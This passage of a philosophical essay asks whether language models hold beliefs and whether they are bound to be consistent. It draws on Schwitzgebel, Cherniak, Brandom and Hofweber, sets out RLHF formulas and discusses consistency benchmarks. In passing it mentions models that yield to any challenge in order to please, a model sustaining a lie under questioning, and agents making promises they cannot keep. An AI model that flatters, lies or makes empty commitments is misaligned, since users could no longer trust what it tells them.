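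An interpretationist would compare the predictions of rival descriptions of the Canberra model. If the model believes that Canberra is the capital and that the parliament sits elsewhere, it should also name Canberra when a question describes the capital in other words, and deny that Australia's parliament sits in its capital. If it has no view about the capital and only a habit of answering one familiar question, its other answers should not follow this pattern. A few more questions would favour one description over the other. A commitment test uses the same questions, but the interpretationist doesn't decide in advance which answers a believer must give.

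### How many consequences a believer must accept

Any commitment test has to include some consequences of a claim and leave out others, because every claim has endless consequences that nobody has thought of. "Canberra is the capital of Australia", for example, entails "Canberra is the capital of Australia or it is raining in Oslo". If believing a claim required accepting all its consequences, no human would believe anything. Anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those that no one has proved. Stalnaker's definition runs into this difficulty because it identifies a belief by the circumstances in which acting on it would succeed. "2 + 2 = 4" and a very hard theorem are both true in all circumstances, so the definition can't distinguish believing one from believing the other.

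Even avoiding contradictions is too much to require in full. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak made this point in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) by considering how long it would take to check a person's beliefs for consistency with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. For $n$ independent claims, there are $2^n$ combinations. For 138 claims, which is far fewer than anyone believes, that is

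$$2^{138} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{41}$$

A computer that checked a trillion trillion combinations every second would need about 11 billion years to get through them.

On the other hand, if a believer need not accept any consequences, Mrs. T believes that McKinley was assassinated, and we are left with an assent test. Cherniak takes a middle position, on which a believer must make some, but not all, of the sound inferences that are feasible and seem relevant to their goals. Missing a difficult inference doesn't count against someone, and neither does missing a pointless one, such as the one about rain in Oslo. Missing an easy and useful inference counts a little, and someone who misses nearly all of those doesn't have the belief.

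This makes the original verdict on the Canberra model look too harsh. Suppose the model also says that Australia has a capital, that Sydney isn't it, and that a visitor who wants to see the capital should go to Canberra. The model has then made several easy inferences. Its answer about parliament counts against it only if it also accepts that Australia's parliament sits in the capital. Even if it does, it has missed one easy and relevant inference among several, so it still has the belief under Cherniak's condition. The case would be different if it also told the visitor to go to Sydney and addressed the government's letters there.

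Cherniak's condition does not specify a number of inferences, and which inferences are feasible depends on who is making them. For a model, feasibility may also depend on how it has to answer. An inference that takes several steps may be too hard if the model must reply with one word, but easy if it can write out its reasoning first. Two testers who make different allowances for this could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

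Schwitzgebel wouldn't regard the lack of a fixed number as a defect. He describes a child who has learned for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans, so she won't conclude that Europeans landed there in 1620. It's reasonable to say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620 if we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, but not for other purposes. The best way to describe her state of mind depends on the purpose, even though the state itself stays the same. By the same reasoning, the Canberra model might have the belief for the purposes of a geography quiz but lack it for someone who wants help arranging a visit to parliament. Testers should therefore report the questions they asked and what they wanted to know along with their results.

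### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel calls his view superficialism because it makes belief depend on facts near the surface, which for him include both behaviour and conscious experience. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a model's internal workings resemble ours. But a model with no conscious experiences would lack one of the three kinds of disposition, so it could at best be an in-between case of a believer. Schwitzgebel expects researchers to disagree for a long time about whether any AI system is conscious, because the theories they would use to decide rest on assumptions that their opponents reject.

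People will want to talk about what models and robots think long before anyone settles this. A nurse needs to know whether a robot assistant knows where the pills are. If someone moves the pills while the robot is away and it rolls to the old drawer, the natural explanation is that it thinks they are still there. Schwitzgebel therefore introduces "belief*", pronounced with or without the asterisk, which is belief without any requirement of consciousness. A language model believes* a claim if it meets roughly these conditions:

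- It consistently states the claim, or something equivalent, when someone asks about it directly.
- It often states the claim, or something consistent with it, when the claim bears on something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies the claim, professes ignorance of it, or denies what straightforwardly follows from it given its other beliefs*.
- When the claim and its other beliefs* straightforwardly imply something important to what it is writing, it commonly says so, or enters a state that makes it more likely to say so later.
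- These dispositions are fairly stable unless the model meets new evidence against the claim.

The condition about direct questions is an assent test. Most of the others make up a commitment test, with limits much like Cherniak's: the implications must be straightforward and must matter to what the model is doing. The stability condition adds that a model shouldn't give up a claim merely because someone presses it to, a requirement that Mrs. T's case didn't bring out.

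In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first said iron, then correctly gave the atomic numbers of manganese, iron and cobalt as 25, 26 and 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. Schwitzgebel concluded that these models didn't have beliefs* on such matters, although they did on widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The two failures are different. Plenty of people have no settled view about waffles and would also give different answers on different days, and there is nothing wrong with that. But the model that said iron contradicted itself within a few lines, even though it had all the information it needed to answer correctly. Both models are now well over a year old, and these examples are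 weak evidence about their successors.

Schwitzgebel thinks the practical difficulty is finding where a model's beliefs* end and its "wobbly responding" begins. He doesn't expect a sharp line. He also predicts that people will eventually drop the asterisk and use "believes" to mean what "believes*" means now.

David Chalmers has proposed a similar idea, "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes a claim if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes it, whether or not it really does. Both terms let people describe a model's behaviour without first deciding whether the model is conscious. Chalmers defines quasi-belief by interpretation, as an interpretationist would define belief, so he doesn't list what the model has to do. Schwitzgebel's list gives a tester more to work with, but it is also easier to dispute, since someone could reasonably want to add to it. For instance,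 they might require a model with access to tools to act on the claim as well as write about it.

### Whether dispositions explain anything

Most philosophers who write about belief are representationalists. They hold that believing a claim means having a mental representation with that content, stored and ready for use in reasoning, rather than having a pattern of dispositions. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), Schwitzgebel himself describes this as probably the dominant view. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, two of his best-known critics, consider it unscientific to describe the dispositions without explaining what underlies them.

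The central argument against dispositionalism is that beliefs cause things, while a disposition by itself causes nothing. Believing there is beer in the fridge sends people to the kitchen, and believing two claims can cause them to believe a third that follows. But a fragile glass stays in one piece until something hits it, and a disposition to go to the fridge likewise needs some mental event to set it off. The cause must therefore be either that event or whatever underlies the disposition. People who believe there is beer in the fridge don't seem to all share one type of brain state, so the representationalist looks for a psychological cause, and the best candidate is a stored representation that becomes active. If that representation does everything we expect of the belief, then it is the belief, and the dispositions are among its effects.

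An example with playing cards supports the last step. People told to pick out the spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, though these are the same cards. The two groups believe different things about their task. A representationalist can explain the difference in speed by saying that one representation contains negations, which take longer to process. A dispositionalist who says that one group is disposed to sort faster than the other restates the difference without explaining it.

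Schwitzgebel denies that an explanation containing "because" has to name an inner cause. The glass broke because it was fragile, and "she went to the kitchen because she believed there was beer in the fridge" may be the same kind of explanation. He also accepts that representations may give people their dispositions. In a blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he calls this his most concessive reply and adds that it may be too concessive, because nobody knows that the mind is arranged so neatly. For example, he believes that his daughter is at school today, that she is at JFK Elementary, and that Kate is in Ms. Salinas's class. It is unclear whether he has three stored representations or only one, from which he quickly derives the others, and if only one, which. A representationalist who says that beliefs are stored causes ought to be able to say which one caused Schwitzgebel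 to set off to collect her. He calls this the Problem of Causal Specification in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023).

This reply is convincing against the idea that the mind stores a separate sentence for each belief. It is less convincing against the example of the cards, because calling the result a disposition doesn't explain why the two groups differ. How much this matters depends on why someone is attributing beliefs. Dispositions are enough for predicting what a model will do next, but an engineer who wants to correct a false belief has to know what produces those dispositions.

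Moore and Botterill (2023) make the other main objection, which doesn't depend on causes, in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. They start from the premise that what people do with a belief depends on their other beliefs and on what they want. Most of us wouldn't drink from a cup that we believed contained hemlock, but Socrates did. So a belief has a typical pattern of behaviour only where people typically want the same things. Believing that it is raining leads people to take umbrellas because most people like to stay dry. Believing that it is 6.30 a.m. gets some people out of bed and sends others back to sleep. Believing that Napoleon died on St Helena leads most people to do nothing, except perhaps say so when asked, and even that depends on their wanting to be informative. If saying so is the only disposition left, the view becomes what Moore and Botterill call the "quiz-game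 version of dispositionalism". They conclude that beliefs are stored information, and that behaviour is evidence of a belief rather than what the belief consists in.

If they are right about Napoleon, testing language models for belief has a serious problem, because most of what researchers ask them is of the same kind, such as which city is the capital of Australia. If such beliefs have no typical pattern beyond a correct answer to a direct question, a commitment test has nothing more to measure, and Mrs. T's answer about McKinley would be as good evidence of belief as anyone else's.

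But the conclusion is too strong, because Moore and Botterill look mainly for what a belief leads people to do and feel. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will also deny that he died in Paris, conclude that he died on an island, and find it odd to read that he gave a speech in France the following year. These are Schwitzgebel's cognitive and phenomenal dispositions, and they don't require any special interest in Napoleon. They do depend on other beliefs, such as that St Helena is an island. Earlier dispositionalists couldn't mention other beliefs without making their definitions circular, because they wanted to replace all talk of beliefs with talk of behaviour. Schwitzgebel has no such aim, so he can accept this dependence. Moore and Botterill would answer that a list of everything the belief leads to, given every combination of other beliefs and desires, would be hopelessly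 long. It would, but people can recognize what follows from a belief without such a list, much as they recognize new sentences of their own language.

The representationalists have the advantage with in-between cases. Schwitzgebel had presented these as a problem for them, arguing that a representation is either in the mind or not. Moore and Botterill, following Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, reply that a representation can be stored without being accessible. Someone who can't recall an old friend's name, but picks it out at once from a list, still has it stored. Someone who feels sure in church that there is a higher power, and argues against it in a seminar, may have two conflicting beliefs. A man who reads that a bridge is closed and drives towards it the next morning may have acted out of habit. Schwitzgebel would describe all three as partly matching a stereotype, which is accurate but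 leaves out what makes them different.

The same distinctions apply to the Canberra model. Its answer about parliament may show that it has no information on the subject, that it has information this wording doesn't bring out, or that it has picked up conflicting information from different texts. Further tests can help to tell these apart. A multiple-choice question or a probe of the model's internal activity might reveal information that an open question missed. A dispositionalist can use these methods too, since each reveals more about how the model is disposed to respond. But the reason for using them is that something inside the model explains its answers, and the representationalist is right about that.

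Schwitzgebel's strongest argument for treating belief as a pattern of dispositions concerns creatures very different from us. In a later post, *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he imagines aliens who say there is beer in the fridge, go there when they want one, and are surprised to find none. He thinks we should say they believe there is beer in the fridge even though we know nothing about what is inside them, because what we care about is how they act, think and feel. A representationalist who agrees, and says such creatures must have a stored representation in some sense, is a dispositionalist using misleading language. One who insists on a particular internal arrangement may have to deny that the aliens have beliefs, and could turn out to be wrong about humans as well.

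The two views nearly always lead to the same conclusion about people, because in people the pattern and whatever produces it occur together. A language model could have one without the other. Suppose a model had learned hundreds of facts about Canberra from separate sentences, with nothing in it connecting them. It might answer so many questions correctly that it closely matched the stereotype. A representationalist could say that it had hundreds of isolated answers, like Mrs. T's, and no belief about which city is the capital. A dispositionalist would ask how it does on questions it hasn't been asked before, since the dispositions have to hold across a wide range of situations. If it still answered correctly, the dispositionalist would say that it has the belief, however odd its internal workings.

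## Whether a model is bound by what follows from its claims

Dispositions describe what a believer tends to do, but they don't explain why we think people who contradict themselves have made a mistake. Suppose a model accepts that Canberra is Australia's capital and that the country's parliament sits in the capital, but says the parliament is in Sydney. A tester looking for dispositions will count the Sydney answer as slight evidence against the model's believing that Canberra is the capital. Another tester might say that the model is committed to the answer "Canberra" because it accepted the other two claims.

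The two testers rely on different meanings of "commitment". Someone who believes one claim has a dispositional commitment to another if they tend to accept it or act on it. They have a normative commitment to it if they ought to accept it given what they have already accepted, whether or not they do. If you sign a contract without reading the last page, you are obliged to do what that page requires, even though you have no tendency to do it.

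The philosopher Robert Brandom explains language in terms of normative commitments in *Making It Explicit* (1994). In his theory, to assert something is to commit yourself to it and become responsible for giving reasons if someone asks. Brandom distinguishes the commitments speakers acknowledge, roughly those they are disposed to avow, from the commitments that follow from these, whether or not the speakers have noticed. Someone who says that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton is also committed to Princeton's being east of Pittsburgh. Brandom thinks the word "believe" is ambiguous. In one sense we believe only what we would avow, and in another we also believe everything that follows from it.

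Brandom describes conversation as a game in which each player keeps score of everyone's commitments. A scorekeeper can work out what follows from a claim using either the speaker's other beliefs or the scorekeeper's own. A tester who knows that Australia's parliament sits in its capital can say that anyone who claims the capital is Canberra is in fact committed to the parliament being there. But to show that a model is inconsistent, the tester must rely only on claims the model itself accepts.

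Isaac Levi, in *The Fixation of Belief and Its Undoing* (1991), makes a similar distinction between doxastic (belief-related) commitment and doxastic performance. People who fully believe some claims are committed to believing everything those claims entail. Their performance is how far they fulfil that commitment in what they say, infer and do. Nobody fulfils it completely, but Levi, unlike Cherniak, does not conclude that less is required. In Levi's view, people should do what they can, and where they fall short they may need a logic lesson or a calculator rather than a change of view.

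On both accounts, a model can hold a belief and fail to do what it requires, so an inconsistent answer isn't necessarily evidence that the belief is absent. The model that says the parliament is in Sydney, for example, may still believe that Canberra is the capital.

If every contradiction could be excused as a failure to honour a belief, no answer would ever be evidence against one, and we would have to say that Mrs. T believed McKinley was dead. We therefore need evidence that there was a commitment in the first place. When somebody points out the conflict, people who have failed to honour a belief usually withdraw one of the claims or explain why the two are compatible, but Mrs. T could do neither. A tester can likewise put a model's two answers side by side and ask about them. Since a model trained to please may give way to any challenge, the tester should also challenge pairs of answers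 that don't conflict.

### From truth to consistency

It is a further question whether models have such obligations at all. Hofweber and colleagues call a system arational if the norms of rationality don't apply to it, and irrational if they apply and the system breaks them. A toaster is arational, while a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational. Their argument that some language models are arational and others are not goes roughly as follows:

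1. Belief has truth as its standard of correctness.
2. Training determines the standard for a model's internal states, by selecting them for what they contribute to.
3. Training on text alone selects states only for how well they help to match that text.
4. So a base model has no beliefs.
5. The text is full of contradictions, so a base model that reproduces them is doing its job.
6. So a base model has no obligation to be consistent. It is arational.
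7. Training for truthfulness can select states for their contribution to true answers, and such states can be beliefs.
8. Inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true.
9. So a model trained for truthfulness ought to have consistent beliefs, and is irrational to the extent that it doesn't.

Human feedback is only one way to bring about the change in step 7. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a camera might do it, if its images affect the model's internal states as sight affects ours. So might training on text that somebody chose because it is true. Text that merely happens to be true would not be enough, because what matters is what the states are supposed to do.

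Hofweber and colleagues contrast base models with people, who they say learn from a world without contradictions. Two newspapers may report different winners of an election, but the election had only one result. A reader who wants to know the result has to choose between the reports or suspend judgment, while a base model has to predict both. The contrast is less clear for facts we learn from other people, since most of us know that Canberra is Australia's capital only from reading or hearing it. The larger difference is that we use what we read and hear to work out what is true, while a base model uses it to predict text.

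The step from truth to consistency is also weaker than it looks for plain beliefs. The Canberra model could remove its contradiction by moving the capital to Sydney as well, which would make it consistent and more mistaken. But for credences there is a stronger argument, due to the philosopher James Joyce. It measures the inaccuracy of a set of credences by the Brier score, which adds up the squared distance of each credence from 1 if the claim is true and from 0 if it is false:

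$$BR = \sum_i \left(v_i - cr(p_i)\right)^2$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if claim $p_i$ is true and 0 if it is false. The model in the Vancouver example, with credences of 0.80 and 0.40, would do worse than one with credences of 0.70 and 0.30, whichever city is the capital.

| Credences | Score if Vancouver is the capital | Score if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
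| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

Joyce showed in 1998 that this holds generally. For any credences that break the rules of probability, there are others that obey the rules and are more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be. So anyone who aims at accuracy has a reason to be coherent even without knowing the facts. Hofweber and colleagues think this applies to a model trained for truthfulness as well as to us, however the model came by its beliefs. If engineers edit a model to change what it says about the capital, the model hasn't changed its mind for a reason, but it still ought to be coherent.

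A fine-tuned model has not left its first job behind. Hofweber and colleagues describe it as under two demands at once, to match inconsistent text and to be truthful, and they don't think people face a similar conflict. A common recipe for fine-tuning gives this idea a concrete form. As Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, set it out, an algorithm adjusts the model to maximize

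$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over requests $x$ and the model's answers $y$, and $r$ is the predicted rating of an answer. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of an earlier version, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the algorithm penalizes the movement. The earlier version has usually had some training as an assistant, so staying close to it is not quite the same as matching the original text. But it learned most of what it knows from that text.

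This makes it hard to say what went wrong when the Canberra model answers "Sydney". It may have failed to be consistent, or it may have reproduced a contradiction it learned from its training text. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that researchers can distinguish the two only by controlling how consistent that text is.

### What human feedback rewards

Step 7 assumes that training can reward truth. But the model that predicts the rating $r$ learns only from people's rankings of different answers. According to Arai and Tsugawa, its training minimizes

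$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that a rater preferred, $y_l$ is the one the rater liked less, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between their scores into a number from 0 to 1. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. Suppose that 70 per cent of raters prefer the answer "Sydney" to "Canberra" when the question is about the capital. The loss for this pair is lowest when $\sigma$ of the difference is 0.70, which gives "Sydney" a lead of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. It would have the same lead if Sydney really were the capital.

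This matters for consistency as well as truth, because raters' majority opinions can contradict one another even when each rater is consistent. Suppose three raters judge three claims about Australia, one at a time.

| | Canberra is the capital | Parliament sits in the capital | Parliament sits in Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
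| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The majority's answers are the same ones that seemed to show the Canberra model contradicting itself. A model that had learned to give whatever answer most raters approve of would contradict itself here without failing at anything it was trained to do, so step 9 doesn't follow if approval is the standard.

Arai and Tsugawa propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, based partly on human feedback, in which what is true for a model depends on agreement among people. But a simple version, in which the majority's view is true, would make all three majority answers true together, which is impossible.

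Hofweber and colleagues themselves raise the objection about raters and leave it open. Their distinction between text that is true by design and text that is true by luck suggests a reply. If developers ask raters to prefer true answers, then a rater who prefers "Sydney" has made a mistake by the standard of the exercise, like a teacher who marks a right answer wrong. A pupil who believes that teacher still has a belief whose standard is truth. The reply has some force, but the pupil already had beliefs before the lesson, and whether the model has any is the point in dispute. Developers also ask raters to reward helpfulness and good manners, so truth is at most one of the exercise's aims.

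The premise is easier to defend when a program checks the answers during training, for instance by running code the model has written. The reward then depends on whether the code works, not on whether anyone thinks it does. For most questions about capitals and parliaments, training still connects a model to the truth through what people have written or approved.

### Whether anyone can hold a model to account

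Some philosophers would deny that a model has normative commitments even if its training had rewarded only truth, because they think a commitment requires someone who can answer for it. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on Brandom to argue that people do all the scorekeeping when they talk to a model. They decide whether its output is correct, they bear the consequences of relying on it, and the output counts for something only if they take it up. They can judge an answer wrong, but the model has made no commitment that would make the error its own.

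For Fenoglio, whether a model is bound by what follows from its claims depends on its position in a practice where others can challenge it, sanction it and stop trusting it, to its detriment, regardless of how capable the model is. Fenoglio holds that no behaviour could show that a model has this position, just as no display of legal skill shows that someone is a judge, and says that this is "by design rather than by evasion". Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

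Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach a similar conclusion about current models, but their argument depends more on what the models are like. They hold that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and others can sanction it. Base models fail the first requirement, while fine-tuned models may meet it but fail the second. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, divide the sanctions requirement into three parts: others keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and fine-tuning arguably makes it sensitive to people's judgments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a chatbot. They compare it to a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and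 recalibrates itself after enough reports. Nobody would say that the thermometer makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it.

The philosopher Reto Gubelmann objects that chatbots can't assert anything because they lack the intentions that asserting requires. In Williams and Bayne's example, ants that happen to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand have asserted nothing. But according to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), Gubelmann also holds that human feedback brings models into some practices governed by norms, which gives their words meaning. The paper replies that people use models within such practices, and that being useful in a practice isn't the same as taking part in it.

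Promises illustrate the problem with accountability. *Empty Commitments* (2026) discusses AI agents that promise things they cannot deliver, sometimes because they will no longer be running when the promise comes due. The person who received the promise can then complain only to the company. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating a chatbot as someone else's spokesman doesn't settle who is responsible for what it says. Responsibility seems to fit the chatbot itself best, so either chatbots don't really speak or we have to broaden our idea of responsibility.

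Williams and Bayne take a position in between. Chatbots do much of what we expect of people who assert things. They defend and explain their claims, usually avoid contradicting them right away, and withdraw them when shown to be wrong. They also switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories. Williams and Bayne compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day. The toddler only partly understands her words, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense, but she learns when someone corrects her. Williams and Bayne call her a "proto-asserter", meaning that she has some of the features of a speaker who asserts, or weaker versions of them, and they think chatbots are proto-asserters too. The thermometer is not one, because it can't explain or defend a reading. Some philosophers reply that speech acts don't come in degrees, since nobody half-promises.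 That seems right about promises, but children do come to assert things gradually.

An even stronger reply to Fenoglio is that obligations to be consistent don't come from other people. Someone who never tells anyone her opinions can still have contradictory ones, and something is wrong with them even though nobody will ever hold her to account. Levi's doxastic commitments likewise bind a believer to the consequences of her beliefs, whether or not anyone else knows what she believes. If Hofweber and colleagues are right that truth is the standard of belief, the obligation comes from that standard. Whether anyone could sanction a model would then matter to whether it asserts, but not to whether its beliefs ought to be consistent.

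Fenoglio would answer that there is no standard without a community. Following Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, Fenoglio holds that nothing about an isolated system determines what counts as following a rule correctly, even in addition. But a language model isn't isolated in that way. English speakers have settled what "capital" means, and a model that uses the word is right or wrong by their standard, as is a child, who didn't set the standard either. Fenoglio has good reason to say that people remain responsible for relying on a model. It doesn't follow that the model is free of every norm, unless being subject to a norm requires being able to enforce it on others.

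### What each side expects of the Canberra model

Suppose again that the model says Canberra is the capital, accepts that the parliament sits in the capital, and puts the parliament in Sydney. Hofweber and colleagues agree with Fenoglio that if it is a base model, it has broken no obligation. If developers have trained it for truthfulness, Hofweber and colleagues can say that it believes Canberra is the capital and ought to accept that the parliament is there, so its beliefs are irrational. We can't predict what the model will say next from the obligation alone. But Hofweber and colleagues observe that rational norms usually have some effect on people, and if they have a similar effect on models, a model given both of its answers together should tend to correct one of them.

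Fenoglio can accept that prediction. On this view, the corrected answer would be another output for people to assess, and if somebody had already printed "Sydney" in a guidebook, the publisher would be responsible for the mistake. Williams and Bayne would correct the model much as they would correct a child, and would see its response as some evidence of how far it takes part in the practice. The two views agree about what the model does but disagree about what it is obliged to do, so we could not decide between them from a transcript of the conversation.

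The doubt about raters is easier to test. If fine-tuning makes truth a model's standard and that standard affects what the model says, the model should contradict itself less, even on subjects where raters are often wrong or divided, whereas contradictions should persist on those subjects if fine-tuning only teaches the model to win approval.

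## Consistency across related questions and decisions

Researchers must decide which answers conflict before they can count a model's contradictions and test whether fine-tuning reduces them. The Canberra model's first two answers conflicted only under an assumption about where Australia's parliament sits. Answers to some pairs of questions can conflict without such an assumption. The table gives one such pair for each of five relations, using the Sydney Harbour Bridge, which opened in 1932.

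| Relation | Pair of questions | What consistency requires |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Did the bridge open before 1930?" and "Was the bridge's opening earlier than 1930?" | The same answer to both |
| Negation | "Did the bridge open before 1930?" and "Did the bridge open in 1930 or later?" | Opposite answers |
| Entailment | "Did the bridge open before 1930?" and "Did the bridge open before 1940?" | Yes to 1930 requires yes to 1940 |
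| Contrapositive | "Did the bridge open before 1940?" and "Did the bridge open before 1930?" | No to 1940 requires no to 1930 |
| Probability | "How likely is it that the bridge opened before 1930?" and "How likely is it that the bridge opened before 1940?" | The figure for 1940 must be at least as high |

Paraphrase tests are the least demanding consistency tests, because they only reword a question about the same claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests that asking a model directly often reveals what it believes in a given context, provided its answers stay the same when the tester rewords the question and it isn't keeping up a lie. But an answer that stays the same under rewording may still change with the surrounding text. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) tests for this by keeping the question unchanged and adding a sentence that gives no hint of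 the answer, such as a remark that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, report that models can stop answering correctly under mild interference of this sort, even when they had given the same answer every time before. They propose also checking a model's answers about neighbouring facts, which turns a repeated assent test into a commitment test.

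Researchers have used negation to measure belief as well as consistency. *Maieutic Prompting* (2022) compares the probability that a model calls a claim $E$ true with the probability that it calls the negation $\neg E$ true:

$$w_E = \frac{P(\text{True} \mid E) - P(\text{True} \mid \neg E)}{P(\text{True} \mid E) + P(\text{True} \mid \neg E)}$$

The result ranges from −1 (firm disbelief) to 1 (firm belief). It corrects for a general tendency to say yes, as the average in the Vancouver example did. But it doesn't show how often the model calls either claim true, since probabilities of 0.08 and 0.04 give the same result as 0.80 and 0.40.

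The rules of probability also govern how credences should change. Suppose a model thinks a claim is as likely as not, and then sees one finding that should multiply the odds by four and another that should divide them by four. After both, the odds should be even again, whichever finding came first. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested this with pairs of short descriptions of evidence that differed only in the direction of the effect. For Qwen3, an open model answering without extended reasoning, the change after both descriptions differed from the combined effect of the two separate changes by 7.54 decibans. This is a factor of about 5.7 in the odds, enough to turn an even chance into 85 per cent. All three versions with further training came closer to the rule. Another system tested, a classifier called Ibis0, shows that a model's credences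 can be accurate on the whole without being coherent. It was well calibrated, meaning roughly that about 70 per cent of the claims it rated 70 per cent likely were true, but it combined opposing evidence badly and gave the same evidence a different weight when that evidence came first.

### What a consistency rate leaves out

In 2021, Hase and colleagues extended an existing collection of questions, Leap-of-Thought, to test whether models' answers respect entailment, meaning whether a model that accepts some claims also accepts what follows from them. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, put such questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. One set consists of "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". A model scored a point if it accepted all three claims, and no point if it accepted the first two but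 denied the third. If it didn't accept both of the first two, the researchers left the set out. Larger models did somewhat better, but the pattern was weak, and a small model, Claude Instant 1.2, was both the most accurate and the most coherent. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model did about as well before fine-tuning as after.

A model that said yes to every question would have scored 100 per cent on this test. *LogiConBench* (2026) reports that the best models already exceed 95 per cent on existing tests of logical consistency, but that language models still often contradict themselves on simple inferences. A high score is therefore weak evidence of consistency unless we know how often the model would accept the consequence without having accepted the premises.

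Suppose a tester gives a model 100 pairs of claims, and in each pair a claim $p$ entails a claim $q$. The model accepts $p$ in 80 pairs, and in 72 of those (90 per cent) it also accepts $q$. This rate ignores the 20 pairs in which the model rejects $p$, though on its own it makes the model look as if it usually accepts what follows from its beliefs. Here are two models that differ only in those 20 pairs.

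| | Accepts $q$ when it accepts $p$ | Accepts $q$ when it rejects $p$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 0 points |
| Model B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 60 points |

Model A accepts $q$ nine times out of ten whether or not it has accepted $p$. Model B's answers about $p$ and $q$ are connected in some way. Model B can still consistently reject $p$ and accept $q$, just as someone who knows when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened will deny that it opened before 1930 and agree that it opened before 1940. The gap is therefore evidence of a connection, but a good model doesn't have to maximize it.

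The contrapositive test shows Model A's inconsistency more clearly. If each model answers yes or no every time, Model A rejects $q$ in 10 pairs and should reject $p in all of them, but does so in only 2, or 20 per cent. Model B rejects $q$ in 22 pairs and rejects $p$ in 14 of those, or 64 per cent. Each model contradicts itself in 8 pairs, which both tests count as failures. The rates differ because the tests divide by different totals, so a paper that reports only one rate can make the same answers look very consistent or very inconsistent.

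Even Model B's gap of 60 points could arise without inference. Suppose some of the pairs are about famous bridges and others about obscure ones, and the training text often states both claims about the famous bridges, in separate sentences, but contains little about the obscure ones. A model that had learned each claim separately would tend to accept both claims about a famous bridge and neither about an obscure one, without either answer depending on the other. To rule this out, a tester has to change what the model accepts about $p$ and see whether its answer about $q$ changes too.

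According to DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, separate learning also causes many contradictions. A model picks up views from many authors, and together these can produce the same discursive dilemma as the three raters. Ordinary training on text includes no step for checking a new claim against the others. The researchers added one by having models write down their beliefs and what followed from them, then training them on that text. Contradictions fell substantially but did not disappear.

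### Separating consistency from accuracy

Improving a model's accuracy tends to raise its consistency even if nothing connects its answers. If a model gets each of two paraphrased yes-or-no questions right with probability $a$, independently of the other, its answers agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

At an accuracy of 60 per cent, the answers from two separate attempts agree 52 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent they agree about 90 per cent of the time. The more accurate model looks far more consistent only because both attempts are more likely to reach the one correct answer.

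The evidence about whether further training makes models more consistent is hard to interpret. *Beyond Compression* (2026) gave models three paraphrases of each mathematics problem and 16 attempts at each paraphrase. The base version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved at least one paraphrase of 53 per cent of the problems but all three paraphrases of only 26 per cent. After all its further training, the figures were 89 and 84 per cent. So among the problems it could solve in at least one wording, the share it failed in another fell from 51 to 6 per cent. Training may have made the model's grasp of a problem less dependent on the wording, but we would also expect this drop if the model had simply become better at mathematics, since its chance of solving any given paraphrase would rise. Not every kind of further training helps, either. DSMath-7B solved all three paraphrases of 21 per cent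 of the problems after training on worked examples, and of 20 per cent after reinforcement learning as well.

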